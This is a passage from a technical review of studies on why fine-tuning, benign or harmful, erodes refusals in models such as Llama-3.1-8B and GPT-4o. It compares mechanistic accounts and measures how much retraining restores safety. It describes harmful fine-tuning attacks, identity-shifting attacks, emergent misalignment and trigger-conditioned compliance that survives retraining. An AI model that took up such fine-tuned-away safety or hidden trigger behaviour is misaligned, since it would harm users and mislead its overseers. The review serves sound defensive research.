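Activation patching can compare an aligned model with its fine-tuned version because the two share an architecture. Both models process the same harmful request. At one layer, the researcher replaces the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the aligned model's, then runs the remaining layers with their fine-tuned weights. If the model now refuses, the aligned state at that layer was enough to produce a refusal, despite any changes fine-tuning made to later layers.

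Guo and colleagues patched the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had about 10,000 extra safety examples, after fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. Their outcome was the refusal margin m from their logit-lens test, which is positive when the model favors a refusing first token. They scored a patch at layer ℓ by

Effect(ℓ) = (m_patched − m_fine-tuned) / (m_aligned − m_fine-tuned).

If the margin is 4 in the aligned model, −2 in the fine-tuned model and 1 after the patch, the effect is 3/6, so the patch restored half of the difference. In the experiment, the effect grew with depth and was largest at the last layer, where the patch restored 96.9% of the difference. Putting the fine-tuned model's last-layer state into the aligned model made the margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

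The 96.9% figure only weakly supports that conclusion. After the last layer, the network just rescales the state and converts it into logits, so replacing the state there almost replaces the prediction. Such a patch should achieve nearly full recovery wherever in the network the damage began. It is more informative that the effect grows with depth, because this means that patching in aligned states from the middle of the network recovered less.

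In their study of explicit harmful training, Lee and colleagues use the last-layer patch only as a ceiling for comparing the other layers. They define the recovery depth as the shallowest measured layer at which a patch restores at least half as many refusals as that ceiling. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused at most 5% of AdvBench requests with layer 12 patched and 77% to 91% with layer 15 patched, against a ceiling of 92% to 96%. Across the six models, the average recovery depth after training on 100 harmful examples ranged from 47% of the way through the network in Tulu-3-8B to 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. Patching in the aligned model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so the recovery came from what the state contained, not from the disruption caused by patching.

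Differences between the two procedures would produce late damage from benign data and mid-network damage from harmful data on their own, so the two results together don't show that the type of data determines where the damage occurs.

| | Guo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 100 Alpaca examples | 100 explicit harmful examples |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA additions to the attention modules |
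| States replaced | Only where the model predicts the first answer token | Every prompt token and every generated token |
| Outcome | Refusal margin at the first token | Share of requests refused in the written answer |
| Result | Effect largest at the last layer | Refusals return at 47% to 81% of the depth |

The choice of which token positions to patch probably matters most. When Guo and colleagues patched a middle layer at one position, the attention modules above it still attended to the fine-tuned model's states for the whole request, which could pull the patched state back toward compliance. Lee and colleagues replaced the states at all positions, so the layers above received only aligned input. Patching every position should succeed at a shallower layer even if the two models had the same damage.

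For harmful training, Lee and colleagues' result shows that the attack's changes to weights above the recovery depth were not enough to abolish refusals once those layers received aligned states. Running the same procedure on a benign fine-tune would be a good test of Guo and colleagues' account. If benign data mainly disrupt the last step from recognition to refusal, a patch in the middle of the network should fail even when it covers every token, because the disruption lies above it.

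Even a real difference in depth would be hard to interpret, because the depth varies with the amount of harmful data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average recovery depth was 38% of the network after five harmful examples and 53% after 100. The depth also changed when Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of that model and repeated the attack. Refusals collapsed as before, but the recovery depth moved from layer 15 to about layer 27. The layer at which damage appears depends partly on which weights are free to change and how long the training lasts, and two runs on the same kind of data could differ in both.

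### How sensitive refusals are to the weights

A complementary approach asks which weight changes would affect refusals at all. Take N harmful requests x_i with refusals y_i, and let g_i be the gradient of log p(y_i | x_i) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix, in the version that Guo and colleagues computed, is

F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ.

For any unit vector v in weight space, vᵀFv is the average of (g_i · v)², the squared rate at which the log-probability of a refusal changes as the weights move along v. The top eigenvalue of F, often called the sharpness, is the largest value vᵀFv can take, and its eigenvector is the direction in which refusals are most sensitive. For a network with two weights and F = diag(9, 1), moving the first weight by 0.1 typically changes the log-probability by 0.3, while moving the second by 0.1 changes it by 0.1. The first direction accounts for 9/(9 + 1)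 = 90% of the total sensitivity.

Guo and colleagues computed this for each weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 harmful requests with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions with correct answers. Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals. The top direction held 49.1% of the total of each matrix's 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals and 27.1% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. If refusals depend on so few directions, fine-tuning that happens to move the weights along one of them could badly damage refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

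Guo and colleagues then tracked the sharpness through training. Extra safety training lowered it roughly 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last layer, by 11.2 times in the MLP's output matrix. In a parallel model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the last-layer sharpness for science answers by only 1.2 times. They interpret these results as further support for their routing account.

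The rise in sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. F depends on squared gradients, which are tiny for tokens that the model predicts with confidence. If the probability of a refusing token falls from 99% to 90%, the squared gradient with respect to its logit rises 100-fold. Guo and colleagues took their harmful requests from the same set they had used for the extra safety training, so we would expect sharpness to be low after that training and higher once the refusals had weakened. The science answers degraded less than the refusals, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 77.4%, which would help explain their smaller rise in sharpness. But lost confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because a general loss should also raise the gradients in the middle layers, where sharpness fell.

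The timing also makes a causal explanation harder to support, because the aligned model was flat before the benign fine-tuning began, and a flat model should be robust to small updates. However, Guo and colleagues found that ASAM, a training method designed to find flat regions, cut harmful compliance after 100 Alpaca examples from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. But ASAM also preserved more of the models' general knowledge, so it may simply have changed them less.

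Guo and colleagues have no Fisher measurements for a model trained on harmful data. The nearest comparison is with Leong and colleagues' explicit harmful and identity-shifting attacks on Llama 2, in which the last layer's MLP also contributed most. All three kinds of data affect the end of the network. This similarity is modest because the last MLP writes almost directly to the output, so nearly any training that changes how answers begin could involve it.

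### Can training drift into the sensitive directions?

The Fisher matrix makes it hard to explain why benign data erodes safety. If refusals depend on a few directions among billions, an update for an unrelated task should almost never point along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the update doesn't have to point along them at first, because the training path later curves toward them.

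The theory assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers to harmful requests and that its sensitivity is concentrated in a small set of directions. It also assumes that the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions, but that the gradient turns toward them as training proceeds, at a rate of at least γ (weighted by the sensitivity F). This last assumption is called curvature coupling.

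The first assumption means that no small change can improve the model's safety answers, so the loss of safety D has no linear term and starts out quadratic in the weight change Δθ:

D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Now treat training as continuous movement down the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss, so that dθ/dt = −g(θ). Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of (∇g)g, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For short times t, the weights have therefore moved by

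Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g.

By assumption, the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The second term has a weighted size of at least γt²/2 in those directions, so the formula for D gives a safety loss of at least about γ²t⁴/8.

A network with two weights shows how this works. Let a control the new task and s control refusals, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −a − k·a·s. At the start, changing s does not affect the loss, so the gradient moves only a. As a grows, raising s also starts to reduce the loss. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about kt²/2, so s has changed even though nothing in the task concerned safety. If safety falls by ½λs², the drop is about λk²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

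When data push against refusals from the first step, s instead grows in proportion to t and the loss of safety grows as t², so doubling the time multiplies that loss by 4. Springer and colleagues treat this direct overlap as the simpler case, which covers tasks that directly change safety-relevant behavior. Explicitly harmful data should belong here. On this theory, training on harmful data and training on ordinary benign data move the weights in the same sensitive directions by different routes, so equally damaged models could look alike inside.

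The routes need not correspond to harmful and harmless text. He et al. chose damaging Alpaca examples because their gradients already pointed toward compliance, so those examples belong with the direct route. The predicted timing also fits poorly with some benign runs. In Qi et al.'s run on chat summaries, most of the damage came in the first ten updates, whereas change along the curved path should start slowly and accelerate. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, because the t⁴ law holds only near the start and describes D, not the share of requests answered. The theory also doesn't predict the direction of change, since D rises whenever the model's answers to harmful requests depart from the original ones, even if the model starts refusing more firmly, as it did after some of Zhang et al.'s runs.

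Springer and colleagues tested part of it on two small models, training them on benign, harmful and intermediate datasets. For each run they computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the total weight change (in compressed form) and F comes from safe answers to test prompts. The table shows average harmfulness after full fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 1.24 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.11 for Llama-3.2-3B.

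| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap with sensitive directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum (chat summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | Low |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | Low |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | Low |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | Not clearly above the rows before |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | High |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | High |
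| Explicit harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | High |

The financial and medical datasets both teach a model to give dangerous advice, so their content is not benign, although Springer and colleagues take their high overlap as evidence that "seemingly benign" data break safety through the same directions as harmful data. The selected Alpaca examples are harmless and did about as much damage as the bad medical advice, yet their overlap score was similar to that of ordinary benign data, not that of the harmful datasets. The researchers suggest that noise from compressing the weights or the variety of topics in Alpaca may be responsible. The score also isn't adjusted for the overall size of the weight change, so a dataset that moves the weights further will tend to score higher.

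With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness for any kind of data. More importantly, the score measures where training ended up, not how it got there. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ because it would have required too much computation, so the curved path is still untested in these models.

Some evidence that curvature matters comes from a much smaller model. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studies what happens when Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, is trained on pretraining data again after fine-tuning. At each step, it splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into a first-order part, from the slope, and a second-order part, from the curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the earlier fine-tuning had mixed less pretraining text with the task data. Safety training is often narrow in this way. But the experiment studies how any fine-tuned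 skill is lost, and does not compare harmful with harmless data.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content regardless of the fine-tuning method. It infers that safety behavior has moved to less influential regions of the weights instead of disappearing, a conclusion closer to suppression. This is in some tension with the 11-fold sharpening in the last layer, although the overall shape of a loss surface could survive a large change in one matrix. The methods also include choices such as LoRA, which are separate from whether the data are benign or harmful.

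### Is the model returning to an earlier state?

Another single-mechanism account is that safety training is small compared with the pretraining that came before it, so almost any further training may move the model back toward its state before safety training. The fine-tuning data would then matter less than the model's earlier training.

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, assume that long early phases of training establish a dominant pattern of behavior and that later phases, including alignment, are shallow displacements from it. They use a stand-in for the dominant pattern, which they do not observe directly, and define a reversion direction v_rev that points from the aligned model's internal states back toward this stand-in. The quantity of interest is the cosine similarity between v_rev and d, the drift in internal states during fine-tuning.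 It would be 1 if the model were moving straight back.

In the main experiment, the cosine between the movement and the reversion direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the drift back is much too large to be chance. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because a network's internal states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and two unrelated changes can share some of these. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the movement (in squared length) that lies along the reversion direction. This share rose from 18% to 42%, so more than half of the movement was still in other directions.

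The blocking experiment is more convincing. Poppi and Lukas prevented the model from moving along v_rev while it trained. With blocking, harmfulness after training fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, and the model learned its new task almost as well. This is good evidence that movement along v_rev contributes to the damage. However, blocking also pushed the model slightly away from its earlier state (the cosine at step 100 went from 0.648 to −0.211), and some of the gain in safety may come from that push.

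Poppi and Lukas present these as results about harmless data and do not claim that v_rev is the only safety direction. An obvious next experiment is to compute the direction once and block it in both a benign and an explicitly harmful fine-tuning run. If both runs erode safety by the same mechanism, blocking the direction should remove a similar share of the damage in each. If training on harmful data also produces something new, such as a habit of complying with any request, much more of the damage should remain in the harmful run.

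In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) study the model's answers instead of its internal states. They let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and ask how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S. Their main assumption is that training on one piece of text changes the network's predictions on another by roughly the same amount throughout fine-tuning.

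The simplest case is an answer of one token, with training that changes the logits of that token and nothing else. Let π be the model's current probabilities and p the distribution of answers in the training data. A step of supervised fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the logits by η(p − π). Write π⁺ for the model's probabilities among aligned answers only, rescaled to sum to 1, and π⁻ for the same among misaligned ones, so that π = Sπ⁺ + (1 − S)π⁻. Differentiating S with respect to the logits gives S(1 − S)(π⁺ − π⁻), and therefore

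ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [ (π⁺ − π⁻) · p − S Σ(π⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(π⁻)² ].

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, depends on the training data. The other two make up the rebound force and depend only on the model. When S is high, the rebound force is usually negative and lowers S. It is strongest when aligned answers are all the same, because the sum of squares Σ(π⁺)² is 1 if the model always gives the same refusal and 0.1 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten versions. With S = 0.9 and misaligned answers spread evenly over ten possibilities, the rebound force is −0.89 with one refusal and −0.08 with ten.

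This equation could account for both kinds of data. Neutral data contribute almost no driving force, so the model drifts under the rebound force alone. Harmful data add a driving force in the same direction as the rebound, which would do extra damage. This would fit Leong and colleagues' finding that explicit harmful training suppresses refusing tokens especially strongly.

The one-token case exaggerates how readily neutral data cause damage, because it treats a question about pasta and a request for a bomb as the same prompt. The full version weights the forces by how strongly training on one prompt affects another, which Huang and colleagues could not measure in a large model. The equation also describes a pull away from whichever kind of answer dominates, without referring to pretraining. In the experiments, the model returned to its original behavior, but the equation does not guarantee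 this.

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of data, unlike most work on mechanisms. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B for safety on one of four datasets, which ranged from a fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. With both kinds of data, models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. In separate runs with harmful data, the safety rate quickly returned to its starting level however long the safety training had lasted.

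So a property of the original safety training affects benign and harmful erosion in the same way, which is some of the better evidence for a shared component. However, Huang and colleagues had trained all their base models on Alpaca to follow instructions before the safety training, and the benign runs used Alpaca again. This may have pulled the models back toward their state before safety training more than unfamiliar harmless data would have. Repeating the benign runs with a different instruction dataset would show how much this matters.

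### Is there a separate place for safety in the weights?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. Several of the accounts above describe sensitive or safety-critical directions as if they were specific to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues started with the difference between each aligned model's weights and those of its base model. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each weight matrix by how much of that difference they account for, and took the subspace spanned by the top k as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful examples and measured how much of each weight update fell inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger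 share of the harmful update than of the math update. The two shares were about the same, and neither was larger than the share in a random subspace of equal size.

When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the math update that lay in the top directions, the model did better at math than when they kept an equally large part in random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful. Any change in the top directions seems to affect behavior strongly. Removing these directions from an update trained on 80% math and 20% harmful data lowered harmfulness and math accuracy together, so it did not selectively improve safety.

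Perhaps the safety directions lie elsewhere, so the researchers also compared the updates with each other. They took the main directions of two updates, as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with k₁ and k₂ columns, and computed

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. All pairs overlapped more than chance. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between the math update and the harmful update, not between the harmful update and the original alignment. The results were similar when they replaced ordinary alignment with training on safe answers only, except that the math update now overlapped most with the safety update.

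On this evidence, benign and harmful fine-tuning change many of the same directions in the weights. But learning math and learning to be safe change them too, so the overlap is weak evidence that both kinds of fine-tuning erode safety in the same way. The same problem weakens any argument that infers a common mechanism from a common subspace, including arguments based on the overlap scores of Springer and colleagues. Their sensitive directions come from the Fisher matrix, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test, and could in principle be specific to refusals. Testing this would require measuring the angle between the top Fisher directions for safety and those for ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues computed both sets but compared only how concentrated they were.

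Comparing subspaces also leaves out the sign of an update. Two updates that move the weights in opposite ways along a direction occupy the same subspace, though one might strengthen refusals and the other destroy them. So even if harmful updates have no distinct subspace, they could still affect safety quite differently from benign ones.

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with the probe results. Ponkshe and colleagues report that internal states for harmful prompts and math prompts span overlapping directions, and that two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlap less with each other than with the math prompts. Yet a frozen probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Both results can hold because the overlap depends on which directions the states vary in, while the probe depends on where the states lie. For example, two clouds of points on a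 sheet of paper can vary in the same two dimensions and still lie on opposite sides of a line.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who propose a defense called AsFT, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They define an alignment direction as the weight difference between a safe and an unsafe model. They find that moving a model along this direction largely preserves safety, while moving at right angles to it quickly destroys safety, and they describe the safe region as a narrow basin. But in a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so their result may only mean that most sizable disturbances harm refusals. It doesn't establish that safety has its own subspace either. The result is also compatible with Springer and colleagues' theory, although the two papers use "orthogonal" differently. If the basin is like a long, narrow valley, the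 safe direction runs along the floor and the sensitive directions run up the walls.

The blocking experiment is the strongest challenge to Ponkshe and colleagues. Preventing movement along a single direction reduced harmfulness with little loss in task performance, which should have suffered more if safety and useful learning were as entangled as the weight comparisons suggest. But Poppi and Lukas restricted that direction in the internal states during training, when the model could still learn its task another way, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues removed a large block of directions from a finished update.

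Results after harmful training vary by model. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce their successful patches to a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, few refusals returned when they wrote the aligned model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers, or when they used the best one-direction summary of the whole patch. In OLMo-2-13B, a one-direction summary could do as well as the full patch. The changes in the weights were simpler, at least after short attacks that trained only the attention modules. Removing the two largest directions from each matrix's update brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% of requests in four models. After eight epochs of training instead of three, the same repair restored only about a third of Llama-3.1-8B's original refusals. A few directions can therefore account for most of the damage from a short harmful run, but longer training on the same kind of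 data spreads the damage across more directions.

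## How much retraining brings refusals back?

Lee and colleagues restored refusals by editing the weights of attacked models, which requires the original weights for comparison. A developer who has only the damaged model can instead train it on some refusals. The number of safety examples or training steps this takes measures how hard the model is to re-align. If a model regains its refusals after far fewer examples than it needed to learn them, some of the original safety training probably survived. If adversarial data remove more of the safety behavior than benign data do, re-alignment should take more examples or steps after adversarial fine-tuning.

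### What counts as cheap

Ten examples sound like very few, but they are evidence of suppression only if a model without safety training would need many more. We can express this as

savings = 1 − (examples needed after erosion / examples needed by a comparable model that never had safety training).

The two models should have the same pretraining and instruction tuning, and initially answer the same number of harmful requests. Both then train on the same refusals until they reach the same low rate of harmful compliance.

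Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model without safety training needs 400 examples. A damaged model that needs 20 has savings of 0.95, so most of what it once learned is still useful. One that needs 380 has savings of 0.05, which would be close to removal. One that needs 500 has savings of −0.25, perhaps because fine-tuning gave it a habit of complying that it has to unlearn first. But if the model without safety training needs only 25 examples, the damaged model that needs 20 has savings of just 0.2, and its quick recovery mostly shows that refusing is easy to learn.

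Researchers who study unlearning already use measures of this kind. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes relearn time, which is the number of epochs a model needs to regain its accuracy on data it was supposed to forget, and a related ratio called AIN. An AIN near 1 indicates that the data are gone, while one far below 1 suggests that some information remains. *UNO* (2025) retrained unlearned image generators and compared them with a control that had never seen the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered less than the control on handwritten digits, which corresponds to negative savings, but more than the control on celebrity faces.

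### Ten refusals after benign fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues retrained their Llama and Qwen models on safety examples after benign fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 benign examples, and 50 did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000. Five times as many safety examples were therefore enough for fifty times as much benign data, though fewer might have worked in either case.

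The second repair worked even though the models had lost other abilities too. Llama-3.1-8B with 256 extra safety examples scored 66.5% on the MMLU knowledge test before benign fine-tuning and 30.6% after 5,000 Alpaca examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on refusals raised its score by only about two points. The model could evidently regain its refusals while most of its other losses remained, so either refusals had survived unusually well or they are unusually easy to teach.

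### The same repair after adversarial fine-tuning

Ten examples can also undo an identity-shifting attack. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten AOA examples for ten epochs, and the share of AdvBench requests it handled safely fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on those refusals, again for ten epochs. The share handled safely returned to about 99%.

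*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, because it tested the same repair on models damaged by all three kinds of data. The repair fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing system security checks answered with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows harmful compliance before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
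|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Samsum | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| Identity-shifting | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| 100 explicit harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 explicit harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 17.0% | 100.0% → 10.6% |

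After repair, versions of the same model scored within about three points of one another, whatever data had damaged them. Repaired Mistral-7B was slightly less safe if it had been fine-tuned to summarize chats than if it had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples. GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0% after a harmful attack was repaired with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial data removes more of the safety behavior than benign data does.

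"One example" somewhat understates the effort, because Zhang, He and colleagues chose it from 256 candidates. They searched for the refusal that best restored a damaged model's original answers to harmful requests while preserving its new skill, so the search used the original model. But less suitable refusals also worked well. Retraining on a single refusal about malware, the least effective one they tried, reduced the share of harmful requests that a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 95.2% to 16.4%.

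*The Art of (Mis)alignment* reports much less success with far more data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on thirteen harmful examples, one for each category of harm, seriously damaged its safety. To repair models attacked with the full set of 390 harmful examples, the researchers used 950 examples from one public safety dataset or 500 from another. They tried six training methods, but recovery was only partial. The best method was DPO, a form of preference fine-tuning, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general ability and worked less well against LoRA attacks. In Gemma-2-9B, which had resisted most of the attacks, several of the repairs made the model less safe.

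The most likely reason for the gap between one example and 950 is the content of the repair data. The preferred answers in the two public datasets only had to be more benign than the alternatives, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues trained on a flat refusal. The amount of retraining needed therefore depends on the repair data as well as on the damaged model, so comparing Guo and colleagues' ten examples after benign training with the 950 after harmful training doesn't show that harmful data do deeper damage.

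### Re-aligning a broadly misaligned model

Some adversarial training changes more than refusals. A model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, may start to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how much retraining would reverse this broad misalignment. They fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after it had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps, or 120 examples by the paper's count, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. When the model was instead trained on correct health advice for the same number of steps, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

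The health result is in one respect better evidence of suppression than any repair that used refusals. Health advice doesn't show how to answer a question about ruling the world, so the model probably retained its acceptable answers to such questions from earlier training rather than learning them from the repair data. Training on harmful answers caused this damage, yet it took little retraining to undo, which again counts against the simple hypothesis.

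However, this retraining reversed broad misalignment rather than a loss of refusals. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse became about as broadly misaligned on the same kinds of bad data, so the misalignment does not depend on losing safety training. Retraining on correct health advice could even weaken refusals, because benign instructions can do so while making a model less malicious. The repair was also incomplete, because some kinds of misbehavior on a wider set of tests had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that training in a different domain mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behavior and leaves more of what the model learned from the bad data.

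Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmful behavior learned in fine-tuning can survive much longer retraining. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Models that passed the standard tests could still give malicious answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Re-alignment took about a hundred examples when measured by the standard tests, but more than 10,000 when measured by prompts with these cues.

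Refusals may be less prone to this problem. Zhang, He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply mainly when a harmful request contained a trigger phrase. It answered 92.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 12.4% without it. Training on their single refusal example, which had no trigger, reduced both rates to 0%. But checking this required knowing the trigger, and someone repairing a model from an unknown source would have to guess which cues to try.

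### Would a model without safety training learn as fast?

Every result so far gives only the numerator of the savings formula. Without the denominator, an equal amount of retraining after benign and adversarial fine-tuning has two possible explanations. Both kinds of data may leave most of the safety training in place, or any chat model may learn to refuse from one example, in which case the test cannot detect a difference. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar problem with relearn time. When the target was the original model's loss, most unlearning methods allowed recovery within one epoch, so relearn time could not distinguish between them. One refusal is likewise the smallest amount of retraining that can be counted in examples, so a finer unit is needed, such as the number of updates.

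Even the number of updates may not reflect the depth of the damage. Zhang, He and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, that training on the refusal reaches a loss within ε of the minimum after about

t ≈ (ℓr/μ) · log(initial excess loss / ε)

updates. Here ℓ is the steepest curvature of the loss, r is roughly the number of directions in which it curves, and μ sets how quickly the gradient grows as the loss moves away from its minimum. The number of weights does not appear, and the starting point appears only inside a logarithm. If each update halves the excess loss, a model that starts at 8 needs four updates to reach 0.5, and one that starts at 16 needs five. Much greater damage might therefore add only an update or two. This fits the experiments, in which versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat damaged by 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples all recovered within ten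 epochs. Nothing in the theorem requires that the model ever had safety training.

The researchers' other explanation for the quick recovery, that one example can stand in for many, has the same limitation. The gradient from one general refusal points in much the same directions as the average gradient over all 256, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. But they measured this in chat models with safety training. The gradients might overlap just as much in a model without it, because refusals are short and resemble one another.

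Some results suggest that the repair taught the models something new. Mistral-7B answered 23.6% of harmful requests before any damage but only 16.4% after the harmful attack and repair. It also had the weakest refusals of the models at the start, yet the single refusal still cut its harmful compliance by 82 points. Much of the repair's effect evidently doesn't depend on having strong refusals to restore.

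The wording of one repaired refusal also suggests that the repair did more than uncover the old behavior. When asked about making a pipe bomb, the original Llama-3.1-8B declined and explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model declined in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost exactly the closing sentence of its one training example. However, this is a single response, and a model could recover its old judgment of what to refuse while copying a new way of saying so.

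Zheng and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, using facts instead of refusals. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on a new set of people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%. The retraining could not have supplied these answers, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model must have retained the facts.

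Refusals lack this safeguard because a model that sees ten of them can learn a rule that covers thousands of other requests, and pretraining has already taught it which requests sound dangerous. Quick recovery on new harmful requests is therefore weaker evidence that the original training survived than quick recovery on new people. The missing control is a model that follows instructions but never had safety training, fine-tuned on the same single refusal. If its harmful compliance also fell to zero, the savings in *Safety at One Shot* would be close to zero for both benign and adversarial data.

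### Faster learning the second time

Huang and colleagues come closest to supplying this control, because they started from base models and did the first safety training themselves. They trained each model on safe answers for a varying number of steps, reversed this with unsafe answers, and then returned to the safe ones. To make the comparison fair, they began the last stage from checkpoints that were about as safe as the model had been before any safety training. The models became safe much faster than they had the first time, and a longer first round made the second one faster. The same happened when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews.

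This is direct evidence of positive savings after explicit harmful fine-tuning. The attack had returned the models' behavior to its starting level, but some effect of the safety training remained and sped up relearning. By the definitions used here, at least part of the loss was suppression. Huang and colleagues report curves but not the number of examples each model needed, so we cannot calculate the savings. The re-exposure runs also used unsafe answers to reverse the safety training. Replacing those answers with Alpaca data, while starting the last stage from the same level of safety, would show whether benign data leave larger savings.

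Their theory suggests that a model's preference for a particular refusal might survive even if it answers safely less often. In the one-token version of their equation, the driving force is (π⁺ − π⁻) · p, which favors safety when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones. Suppose two models each answer safely 30% of the time and are trained on data that always contain the same refusal. The first model, which once had safety training, uses that refusal for 80% of its safe answers, and the second for only 10%. Neither uses it in misaligned answers. The force is 0.8 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The rebound force offsets part of this advantage, but the first model still learns much faster.

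In this example, the model has kept a tendency to word refusals in a certain way, but it may not have kept any improvement in judging which requests are harmful. The experiment cannot separate the two because the last stage reused the data from the first. Retraining with refusals in a new style, on kinds of harm that the first round did not cover, would reduce the benefit of remembered wording and measure more cleanly what else survived.

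### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. Retraining on ten refusals and no ordinary requests could easily push a model toward refusing everything, so a repair counts as recovery only if the model still answers harmless requests.

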